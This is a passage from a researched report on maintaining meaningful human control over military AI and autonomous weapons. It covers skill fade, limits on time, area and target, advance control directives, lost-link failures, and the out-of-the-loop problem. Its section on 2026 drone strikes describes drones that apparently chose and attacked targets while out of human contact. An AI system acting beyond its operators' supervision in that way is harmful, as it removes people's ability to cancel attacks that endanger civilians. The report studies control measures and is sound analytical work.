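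Boardman and McNeish want debriefings to cover how people use the technology as well as how it performs, along with the other systems it connects to. They consider this especially important just after a system enters service and after engineers retrain a model. Hawley listed inadequate feedback among the reasons why crews in the 2006 Patriot exercise didn't improve.

### How fast do skills fade?

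A crew can pass all of this and still lose skills it doesn't practise. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, so some of the skills they would need to keep track of aircraft in Iraq had atrophied (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Automation has a similar effect, because it does the ordinary work that used to keep people in practice. Judgement seems to suffer more than manual skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' manual flying was mostly intact, if a little rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. An operator who must take over from targeting software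 mostly needs these mental skills.

Skills can fade quickly. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before the clinics introduced AI with the three months after. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so patients or workloads may have differed between the periods. If AI caused the drop, experienced specialists' detection rate fell by about a fifth within months.

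The best summary of how unused skills decay is from 1998, when Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the typical person performed worse than roughly 92% of newly trained people. People lost skill at thinking tasks faster than at physical ones.

None of these studies gives a refresher interval for people who supervise weapons. American airline captains generally return to the simulator every six months, but that interval comes from regulation rather than from measurements of how quickly skills fade, and the Polish results suggest that six months may be too long for judgement. A unit would do better to measure how quickly its own operators' performance declines. For example, if they catch 90% of planted errors just after the course and 80% three months later,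 and the commander wants at least 85%, they need a refresher after about six weeks, assuming a steady decline. People usually forget fastest at first, so the unit should also test them in the first month.

More practice during initial training can delay skill loss. In a 1982 US Army study, Joel Schendel and Joseph Hagman taught reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun. Eight weeks later, those who had kept practising after getting it right did at least as well as those who had taken a refresher halfway through that period. Taking apart a gun is a fixed routine, though, and it isn't clear that extra repetition preserves judgement equally well.

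Armies also lose skill when people leave. The Patriot operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed had an average of 2.9 years of experience with the system, while the trainers had 13. Refresher training can restore what soldiers once knew, but it can't replace the roughly ten additional years of experience their trainers have.

### Can a soldier refuse the machine's advice?

Training an operator to spot a wrong recommendation is of little use if she expects trouble for rejecting it. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. By his own account, his superiors then reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

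The Patriot crews worked in a culture that discouraged doubt. Hawley describes how success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led to complacency, until crews learned to trust the system without question. After the shootings, the same institution recommended a reprimand for a man who had failed to overrule the system. A soldier who learns from that may start overruling it too often, and a crew that dismisses a real missile can lose a whole camp. If superiors punish only one kind of error, operators will tend towards the other.

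It helps to judge people on the quality of their decisions. In another flight simulation, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Commanders can apply this by asking what the operator checked and what she knew at the time. If she had reasons for a refusal that later turns out to be wrong, they may give her a lesson rather than a bad report. They shouldn't praise her for approving something without checking it, even if the approval turns out to be right.

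Reporting needs similar protection. Boardman and McNeish call for ways to report mistakes and loss of control so that organisations can deal with them in time. Under a tested American system run by NASA, civil pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and investigators learn about dangers that would otherwise go unreported. An army couldn't promise immunity for an unlawful killing, but it could protect a lookout who reports that he has been confirming targets without reading the images. The army could then learn about the problem before anybody died.

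Hawley cites aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines as organisations whose crews work under pressure and stay wary even when everything works. He says Patriot units didn't meet that standard in 2003 and still didn't in 2017. He also warns that a culture of wariness often puts a unit at odds with the organisation above it.

An army can test whether its soldiers are free to reject a system's recommendation. In an exercise, a senior officer presses an operator to approve a recommendation that the instructors know is wrong. If she rejects it when she is alone but approves it when a colonel presses her, more lessons about the software won't help. The army could also compare the later evaluations of officers who rejected correct recommendations with those of officers who accepted wrong ones, to see which mistake hurts an officer's evaluations more.

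### Courses in 2025 and 2026

Official rules in the United States and Britain require training for autonomous weapons or military AI, and armed forces have started new programmes. In December 2025 the US Army announced a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. It planned to select the first officers in early 2026 and give them graduate-level education and practical experience building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. If units have enough of these officers, they could explain a system's limits to commanders.

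In the same month, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models, and offered free training to everyone who uses it. This training reaches far more people, but it is mostly about using AI with confidence in everyday work. Learning to draft reports quickly with a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach an analyst to find the errors in them. In August 2025, the Army also began a course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, that teaches soldiers to build and fly small attack drones. The students practise direct control, which helps when they have to take over from a machine but doesn't teach them to supervise one.

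There appears to be no public study of whether any of these programmes improves human control. The closest is the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, which couldn't isolate the effect of the cadets' education. Drzymala and colleagues recommended standard measures of supervisory skill in 2019, because Patriot evaluations usually recorded outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the missile. A crew can get a good outcome without supervising well if it agrees with a computer that happens to be right.

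A school could run the missing study with its normal intake by randomly assigning students to the old course or the new one, then giving everyone the same exercise with a planted error that neither group had seen. If half the students from the old course and 70% from the new one catch the error, about 90 students in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the exercise after three and six months would show how much of the gain remains and when students need a refresher.

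## How is control kept when conditions change or communications fail?

A well-trained operator with a tested system can still lose control within minutes if conditions change. To keep control, she and her commanders need to know which changes are dangerous, notice them early and have a response ready.

### What wears control away

Five common changes weaken control during use, and each tends to damage a different one of NATO's six dimensions first.

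| Change | What tends to fail first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events speed up | Time | Alerts take forty seconds each and arrive every twenty |
| One person gets more systems | Situation understanding | The operator last looked at the fifth aircraft's surroundings eleven minutes ago |
| The system leaves its operating envelope, the conditions in which tests have shown that it works | Ability to predict behaviour | Nobody has flown the aircraft in a snowstorm |
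| The link fails | Ability to affect the system | An order to turn back never arrives |
| AI systems feed one another | System understanding | A target's score depends on another program's guess |

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief shows how the war in Ukraine shortens the time for decisions. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. People still validate those targets, but Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each one. The article defends this because waiting for approvals in a mass attack could lead to more deaths. That argument is fair for shooting at drones, which have nobody on board, but much weaker when people may be in or near the target.

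Taking on extra aircraft can leave an operator with older information about the ground below each one, even if she still has time to answer every alert. If she watches six aircraft in turn for a minute each, each one goes unwatched for five minutes at a time. If a colleague falls ill and she takes over his six, that gap grows to eleven minutes.

When a system leaves its operating envelope, the screen often looks the same. Image software trained on dry summer roads will still label a vehicle in the snow, and will display the label with no less confidence. The researcher Ayeza Areej warns in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that weapons that keep learning after delivery, and so need repeated testing, may also change their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

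A link can also fail partially. The operator may still receive pictures but be unable to send commands, so she can watch an attack but not stop it. Or she may be able to steer the aircraft but receive no pictures, so she doesn't know what is in front of it. A unit that prepares only for a complete loss of communications will be unprepared for either case.

Connected AI systems can make weak evidence look strong by counting it twice. Suppose one vehicle in ten on the valley road is a launcher, and an image of one vehicle multiplies the odds that it is a launcher by six. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. One program then writes the image into an intelligence report. A second program treats the report and the image as independent and multiplies the odds by six again, to 36:9, or 80%. The operator sees two sources that agree, but both are based on the same image.

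Freedom of choice is missing from the table because people usually take it away through orders. For example, a new headquarters might take over the brigade and forbid operators to delay an attack. An enemy can cause most of the changes in the table on purpose, by jamming the link, attacking in large numbers or disguising vehicles.

### Limits on time, area and target type

The simplest way to retain control is to limit what a system can do while nobody is supervising it properly. The sample NATO requirements presented by Boardman and McNeish include the ability to limit a system's effects by time, place or permitted behaviour.

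Limits on time, area and target type depend on different capabilities. A time limit requires only a working clock. An area limit requires the aircraft to determine its position. A limit on target type requires the software to recognise the target, which is the capability most likely to fail in snow or smoke. Planners should therefore rely on time and area limits to prevent the worst effects, and treat the limit on target type as an extra restriction.

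A short time limit also restricts the area an aircraft can reach. An aircraft that flies two kilometres a minute can reach any point within 20 kilometres in ten minutes, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. In thirty minutes it can reach about 11,300 square kilometres, so planners who triple the time without also limiting where the aircraft can fly have nine times as much ground to check for villages.

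They can also write limits that tighten when control weakens. With a good link in clear weather, an aircraft might search for an hour and attack after the operator approves. If the link fails, the aircraft might search for ten more minutes but lose its permission to attack. If the light falls outside the tested range, the aircraft flies home. The drawback is that attacks stop when the fighting may be at its worst, so some commanders will want to loosen the limits.

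### Shifting tasks as the workload changes

An overloaded operator can also give some of her work to the machine and take it back later. Van Diggelen and colleagues think control in a human-machine team depends mainly on a proper division of tasks, which can change when circumstances demand it. But they warn that an automated car on a motorway shouldn't unexpectedly hand the driver a difficult traffic situation. By the same logic, a military system should shift tasks before the workload peaks rather than during the peak.

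In 2009 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied people who supervised simulated air and ground vehicles while watching a map for changes. Some identified every target themselves, some had software that always helped them identify targets, and some had software that helped only when they began to miss changes on the map. Both kinds of help worked better than none, and the part-time help reduced workload and improved attention to the map more than the constant help did.

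That experiment supports shifting tasks in general, but target identification is a poor task to hand to software when a mistake could kill somebody. The brigade's operator could instead hand over flying, pointing the cameras and sending routine messages. To stop a task from switching back and forth, the software could take over the cameras when four alerts are waiting and return them only when fewer than two are. It should announce each shift, because otherwise she may think the software is watching something that it has left to her. If she is still overloaded after handing over all these tasks, she needs fewer aircraft.

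### A display that warns when control is weakening

To use any of these measures in time, the operator has to know that her control is weakening, and overloaded people can be slow to notice. The console could warn her, mostly using data it already has.

If an operator has three open alerts that all expire in ninety seconds, and she usually needs forty seconds for each, the console can show that she is thirty seconds short before she misses one. It can also show the delay on the link, the age of the latest picture from each aircraft, how many independent sources support a label, and whether the weather is within the tested range. Freedom of choice is the hardest dimension of control to display, because no sensor records pressure from a superior.

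The display should show the worst reading rather than an average, along with a remedy such as passing an aircraft to a colleague. The warning should also go to an officer who can reassign aircraft, because an overloaded operator is least able to read another gauge. If the warning often sounds without good reason, both the operator and the officer will learn to ignore it.

No published trial seems to have tested such a display with weapon crews. The nearest evidence comes from a 2013 study by Tove Helldin and colleagues, in which 59 Swedish drivers used a simulated automated car in snow. Some drivers saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. They took over faster when they needed to than the other drivers did, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. Each driver had only one machine to watch, so an operator watching six might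 benefit less.

### A team that watches the whole network

If two programs count the same photograph twice, no operator's display will show the error, because each console can be working correctly. Boardman and McNeish want organisations to monitor connected systems for undesired behaviour that arises from their connections. A separate team with no targets of its own to process could do this.

The team would keep a current map of which program feeds which, and look for loops in which a program's output comes back to it as new evidence. Every day it could trace a few targets back to the original sensors. It could also insert a harmless, clearly marked test record into one system and see where it turns up. If the team found a loop, it would need the authority to disconnect a feed, or at least to have a commander do so within minutes.

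Financial markets show that a human team may still be too slow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Prices began to recover soon after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which is less time than a team would need to meet. The team therefore has to set automatic cut-offs for fast networks in advance. These need more care in war than in a market, because cutting off a radar feed during a missile attack could be worse than the error the cut-off was meant to contain.

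### How to write control down in advance

Where supervision is likely to fail, people have to rely on prior control, which they can write down as directives, work agreements and abort conditions.

#### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, which would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do when nobody can supervise it in real time. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt reasons that people can speed up trained reactions but not careful deliberation, so they should deliberate beforehand, when they have time and can consult experts.

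Devitt applies this to swarms, to systems too fast to follow, and to systems too slow to hold a supervisor's attention. For example, an uncrewed submarine crossing an empty ocean at a few knots gives its supervisor almost nothing to monitor for long periods.

In *advance control planning*, people work with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials before anyone signs a directive. They continue until they are confident that it can identify legitimate targets and that people will be answerable for its use. Simulators help because they can change the speed of events. Engineers can slow down a cyber-defence system so that people can examine each decision, or speed up the submarine's voyage so that its decisions come at a pace that suits people. For a swarm, they can run many simulated missions to show people how much the results vary.

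Devitt proposes the method without prescribing the legal or operational limits for any particular weapon. An invented directive for the brigade's aircraft might contain the following:

- **Purpose:** stop the rocket fire on the camp.
- **Permission:** between 06:00 and 08:00, attack launchers with raised tubes inside the marked area, if two cameras agree and the software detects no people within 200 metres.
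- **Prohibition:** attack nothing on the road or within 500 metres of the village.
- **Evidence:** the trials that support the permission, and the weather and terrain they covered.
- **Expiry:** 08:00, or earlier if the weather leaves the tested range.
- **Signature:** the commander who authorises the attacks, with the names of the lawyer and engineer who advised.

Devitt sees such a document as a contract that makes the limits of trust explicit. After a wrongful attack, investigators can compare what the aircraft did with what the commander permitted. If the aircraft stayed within the permission, they can ask why the commander thought the permission was safe, and if it didn't, they can question the engineers and testers. Devitt concedes that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that nobody designed.

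#### Work agreements

A directive authorises the machine to act, while a work agreement divides duties between the machine and the people. Each line of the agreement needs a condition, a person or machine to act on it, and a deadline. For example, an aircraft that finds a possible launcher sends two pictures to its operator and waits. The operator must answer within two minutes. If she doesn't, the aircraft sends the pictures to a second operator, and after four minutes without an answer it resumes its search.

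The advantage of this agreement is that it sets duties for people too. If the operator regularly takes three minutes, the unit can see that she is breaking the agreement and ask whether she has too much to do. But the machine can't be held responsible for its part of the agreement, so the army has to name the person who will be.

#### Abort conditions

An abort condition needs a trigger that the machine can measure, an action and a safe end state. "Abort if the situation changes" is useless because the aircraft cannot measure whether the situation has changed. Testers can check a condition such as "abort if anything warm moves within 100 metres of the target", although a sheep would also trigger it. Planners have to decide how many needlessly aborted attacks they will accept to avoid killing a bystander.

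They also have to specify where the aircraft goes after an abort, because one that breaks off above a town with two minutes of fuel left will soon have to come down. They need to know the last moment at which an abort works, and have the aircraft check the conditions just before then.

#### When no instruction fits

Sooner or later the aircraft will encounter something its rules don't mention, such as a launcher on a river ferry. If the rules list what it may attack, it will leave the ferry alone, but if they list only what it may not attack, it can attack the ferry. A list of permitted targets is therefore much safer for unsupervised weapons.

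Holding fire isn't always the safest default. A ship under missile attack may sink if its gun doesn't fire at an unfamiliar object, so a commander might let the gun fire at anything fast and low over open water. Instructions can also conflict. If the aircraft must fly home when the link fails but the only route home crosses the village, planners need to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

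An even harder problem is that the aircraft may not detect that no instruction fits. Image software usually assigns any object to one of its existing categories. If it labels a lorry carrying long pipes as a launcher, the aircraft will apply the permission instead of the default. Only limits that don't depend on recognition, such as those on time and area, will still hold.

### A robot in a tunnel

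In one scenario from NATO's work on human control, people release a robot into a tunnel, after which no communication is possible and they can't intervene. The details below are invented to show what prior control could and couldn't do in such a case.

The tunnel is 400 metres long, and the brigade believes it ends in an ammunition store. The robot carries an explosive charge and moves at half a metre a second, so it reaches the end in about 13 minutes.

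| What is at the end | Instruction that applies | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition crates and nobody nearby | Place the charge, start a 30-minute timer and leave | Places the charge |
| A person it can detect | Leave at once with the charge | Leaves |
| A locked steel door | None | Follows the default and returns |
| Ammunition crates and a child asleep under thick blankets, whom its sensors miss | The instruction for an unoccupied store seems to apply | Places the charge |

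An extra rule about children wouldn't help in the last case, because the robot doesn't detect the child. The planners could instead leave time for people to correct the error. The robot needs 13 minutes to come out with its recording, and another robot would need 13 minutes to go in and disarm the charge. A 30-minute timer leaves people about three minutes to study the recording, while a 60-minute timer leaves them about 33. With the longer timer, people can still prevent the explosion without any change to the robot or its software.

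It would be better still to send the robot in first without a charge. When it returns, people can look at its pictures, take twenty minutes to decide, and send the charge only if they see no reason not to. The pictures will be about 47 minutes old when the charge arrives, but soldiers at the entrance can see whether anyone goes in meanwhile. That check fails if the tunnel has a second entrance, which the first trip may not reveal.

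Under NATO's working description, preventing a future effect counts as control, so people can have control over the robot even when they can't reach it. They plausibly have control in the version with two trips. If they send an armed robot into an unexplored tunnel on a short timer, they have chosen to take a risk, but they have little control over what happens.

### Should command replace control?

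The tunnel robot acts somewhat like a soldier who has received orders and is now out of radio contact. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds on that resemblance and proposes replacing meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*, a phrase Devitt had already used.

One argument is that the idea of control "assumes low-level machine autonomy and a micro-management approach". On this view, the human role moves from control to command as machines do more by themselves, and requiring control holds the machines back. Military doctrine distinguishes command from control. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is a narrower authority over part of what other organisations do, and mostly concerns carrying out orders.

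Their model is *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching command philosophy. A commander sets out the *intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state, along with how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues cite a description in which the commander establishes the intent, assigns roles and responsibilities, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress.

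The proposal makes a named person with real authority responsible, which is better than blaming the last operator to act. It also suits weapons that no one can supervise continuously. But the micromanagement criticism applies only to a narrow idea of control. Under NATO's dimensions, limits that people set in advance already count as control, and no one has to steer the weapon.

Mission command also relies on human subordinates' judgment and legal accountability. A lieutenant who finds a school where the order mentioned a barracks can work out that her commander wouldn't want the attack. She can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish her if she obeys it. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty of applying mission command to machines, since they mark several of its principles as both applicable and inapplicable. If a commander's intent has to become a list of permitted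 targets before a machine can use it, command turns back into prior control. Losing the communications link also removes the commander's fourth function, monitoring, just when a human subordinate's judgment would matter most.

#### Can an earlier decision answer later facts?

Both command and prior control face the objection that nobody can decide in advance about civilians who arrive later. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander without a communications link can't see either of these things or respond to them.

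The medical comparison strengthens the objection. In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills, which record a patient's wishes about treatment, had largely failed, partly because people can't predict what they will want in an illness they have never had. They recommended naming a trusted person to decide instead. A robot cut off in a tunnel can't contact such a person. Commanders also impose risks on villagers who haven't consented to them, whereas patients accept risks to themselves.

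Soldiers already act on earlier decisions, because every shell takes time to land. The delay matters more when an important new fact is more likely to arise during it. Suppose an event that should stop an attack happens in a certain area once every ten hours on average. By the same arithmetic as for neglect tolerance, the chance that it happens is about 0.1% during a shell's 40-second flight and about 18% during two hours of unsupervised flight. A commander can reduce the risk by shortening the flight, choosing emptier ground or setting abort conditions for the most likely surprises. She is still responsible for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

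This reply works for short missions in simple places, such as open sea or a guarded tunnel. In a town, important facts arise every few minutes and machines can recognise few of them, so a commander who can't keep a link to the weapon shouldn't release it there. Buying a weapon that shows its operators nothing also shouldn't free an army from its duty to cancel an attack.

### Two reports of drones attacking without a link

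In the summer of 2026, journalists reported two cases in which drones had apparently killed people while out of contact with an operator. But The Cipher Brief describes full autonomy as rare in Ukraine, where most systems use autonomy for the final approach, navigation or collision avoidance.

#### The Ukrainian test

*New Scientist* published the first-hand report on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). But the test it described happened about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut.

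The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. There were ten drones, according to Tom's Hardware. Kokhanovskyy said they flew to the front in "Terminator Mode" to destroy whatever they found in a certain area. They sent no video, and AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "there is no connection to the drone at all". Pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the conclusion was that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

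This is weak evidence that the drones killed anyone. The only source is a man who sells drones, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Nobody watched the attack, and on an active front something else could have killed the soldiers before the other drones arrived. Small Wars Journal sensibly adds "if confirmed", but AVbrief's headline presents the deaths as fact.

If the account is true, the operators limited the area and, through battery life, the duration, but they set no meaningful limit on targets, so a soldier trying to surrender would have been targeted like any other.

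#### The Russian strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators believe that operators sent the drone to the station and that it then chose its exact target, probably propane tanks. The *New York Times* reported their evidence on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises it.

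The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers and cameras in drones of this type, but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. They said an unencrypted module contained terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack.

Other reports support parts of this account. Zakharchenko (2026) described such drones in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* three days before the deaths. *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026) reported that Ukrainian units shot some down in late June, though it focuses on one manufacturer's interceptors. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the minicomputer was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian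 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

The missing antenna doesn't prove much by itself, because a drone could also fly a fixed route without one, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is much better evidence that the software chose targets, but the public has only Ukrainian experts' account of what it contained. The two wrecks that reporters saw came from drones that hadn't exploded, and Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, this is the first documented case of its kind. Rzeczpospolita includes that condition, but The Insider leaves it out.

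The three deaths are well established, and it is fairly well established that Russia was flying drones with the hardware to recognise targets. It is reasonable to infer from similar drones that this one chose its own target, but nobody has publicly proved it. The evidence is still considerably better than for the Ukrainian test, because reporters could examine hardware instead of relying on one man's account.

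The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded there, apparently without reaching the tanks. Even a perfect limit on target type would not have saved the people beside that wall, because such a limit restricts what a drone aims at, not where it explodes when it misses. If the Ukrainian account is right, people made the most important decision before take-off, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

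## How is control lost during a mission, and how is it regained?

Once a drone with no radio link is launched, nobody can regain control of it. With most other systems, an operator who loses control during a mission may be able to regain it, but she needs more than a working radio. She can lose the link to the machine, her understanding of what is happening, or her authority to decide, and each loss has its own remedy.

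### Link, understanding and authority

When the *link* fails, the operator can't send commands, receive pictures, or both. A console can usually show this within seconds.

People can lose their *understanding* without any alarm. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the pilots had pulled the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and they never recognised it. The engines and flight controls worked throughout the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

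*Authority* is lost when nobody knows who is in charge, or when two people each think they are. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Controllers aboard an American radar aircraft had been in contact with both the helicopters and the fighters but did not stop the attack. Investigators found that the controllers did not clearly understand who was responsible for the helicopters.

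The brigade's operator could experience all three losses within a few minutes. Suppose her link to an armed aircraft fails for six minutes, and her commander tells a colleague to take over the aircraft. When the link returns, her screen looks normal, but she doesn't know that a friendly patrol has entered the farmhouse next to the target. She and her colleague can also now both send orders to the aircraft.

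### What uncrewed aircraft do without a link

Engineers expect communication links to fail, so they store a lost-link procedure on uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft and its ground station exchange signals continuously. If the aircraft receives nothing for a set time, it starts the procedure, which usually combines three actions.

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link may *loiter*, circling at a chosen point until the link returns. Climbing first often helps, because many radio links need a clear line of sight. The aircraft may also *return* to base along a stored route, or *land*, either at its base or, if fuel is short, at a place planners chose beforehand. In American airspace, it also transmits transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that its pilot has lost the link.

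A good procedure lets people predict what the system will do while the operator can't affect it, which preserves one of NATO's six dimensions of control. Controllers who know the route can keep other aircraft away from it. Operators have to update the procedure during the flight, because a route home that was empty at take-off may be full of helicopters two hours later.

The waiting time before the aircraft starts its lost-link procedure is a compromise. If it waits only one second, it will abandon its task at every brief loss of signal, but if it waits five minutes, it may fly a long way without supervision. If the link is unstable and every brief reconnection resets the timer, the aircraft may never start the procedure, even though no reconnection lasts long enough for the operator to do anything.

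### The Navy helicopter that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, a lost-link procedure failed near Washington, D.C., while the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the helicopter was supposed to follow a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the base. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010).

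The helicopter should then have returned to the airfield and landed. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said this "did not happen as planned". Instead, it flew about 23 miles north and northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city.

A Navy captain said in a statement carried by The Register (2010) that the operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field. DefenceTalk reports that they regained control after 20 minutes, while IEEE Spectrum repeats a *New York Times* figure of about 30 minutes.

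Meanwhile, officers elsewhere had to consider what to do if the operators failed to regain control. North American Aerospace Defense Command was about to send F-16 fighters to intercept the helicopter. DefenceTalk quotes an admiral who described the choice between letting it "run out of gas and hopefully crash in a farmer's field" and shooting it down, perhaps over people's homes. He said the military had not been close to shooting.

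The Navy blamed a software anomaly that had let the helicopter depart from its stored procedure. The Register also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. The Navy restricted the fleet's operations and modified the software. Flights were due to resume on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010).

The operators recovered the helicopter because they had a spare station and enough time to use it. The helicopter covered 23 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, an average of 46 to 69 miles an hour. At that speed, it would have needed another 35 to 52 minutes to reach Washington, even on a straight course. It was also on a peacetime test flight, with nobody trying to jam it. The operators' success is therefore weak evidence that a crew could recover an armed drone seconds from its target.

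#### A recovery that cut off the fuel

In April 2006, a similar change of console stopped the engine of a Predator B, a large surveillance drone, during a flight for US Customs and Border Protection. The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the one beside it, where a lever was in the position that cuts off the engine's fuel. He hadn't followed the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles before switching.

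The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The crew cut the link so that the lost-link procedure would make the drone climb, but it couldn't climb without engine power. It crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone.

The pilot had a working console again within moments, but his first effective command through it stopped the engine. Going through the checklist was the only way he could have found out what the new console was about to do, though it can seem like a waste of time when a console has just frozen.

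### Why a safe state may not exist in combat

Loitering, returning and landing are fairly safe over friendly territory. In a war, an enemy who jammed the link may also be able to shoot down a circling aircraft. An aircraft that flies straight home can show the enemy where its operators are. If it lands, the enemy may capture it and study its software. A munition with a live warhead may have no safe way to land.

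In September 2009, an American crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan. As it flew towards Tajikistan, an American fighter destroyed its engine with a missile. The crew then regained the control link, but the only useful thing left to do was steer the falling aircraft into a mountain.

Rules can settle in advance some of what a weapon does when communications fail. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) analyses the American directive, which requires a weapon that can't attack as intended to request human input or stop. Without a communications link it can't request input, so it must stop. The 2012 version also prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets when communications failed.

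Since ending an attack can also cause harm, planners should choose a separate default for each phase of a mission. An aircraft searching for launchers might fly home, one that has begun an attack might climb away and circle, and a munition too low on fuel to circle might dive into a field that the planners have checked. Planners can record these choices in an advance control directive. If every available default could kill civilians, the commander should know that before deciding whether to launch.

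### Why people who only monitor take over badly

An operator who has been watching a machine is poorly prepared to take over from it, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those for whom the system had made all the decisions took longer to decide than people who had been working without it. They were about as aware of the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant.

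People who only watch a machine get much less feedback than they would by acting and seeing how the situation responds each time, and their attention may have drifted. The machine is most likely to fail when the task becomes difficult. As the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, the people watching must then deal with an unusual problem using skills they have had little chance to practise because the machine was doing the task.

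*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that people may freeze when an AI system unexpectedly hands over control, because the brain needs time to process what has happened, and that the system may misinterpret the person's intentions and respond unexpectedly. For example, an operator who steers left to get a better view could set off an avoidance routine that turns the aircraft right. The system should therefore stop acting on inferences about the operator's intentions while she takes over, and show which functions it still controls.

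### How long does a takeover last?

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers in simulated cars that steer themselves until an alarm signals the driver to take over. This time usually runs from the alarm to the driver's first action, such as turning the wheel or braking.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, compared average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they held a device or were looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect.

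When setting a time limit for taking over control, the spread of take-over times matters as much as the average. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that the average and the spread are closely correlated, so conditions that slow down the average driver also tend to make drivers differ more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could have been much longer than the averages they analysed, and that collisions come from the outliers. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over without urgency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

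#### Hands on the wheel aren't enough

A driver who has touched the wheel may not yet be driving well, so a quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers with more time available generally take longer to take over but do it better.

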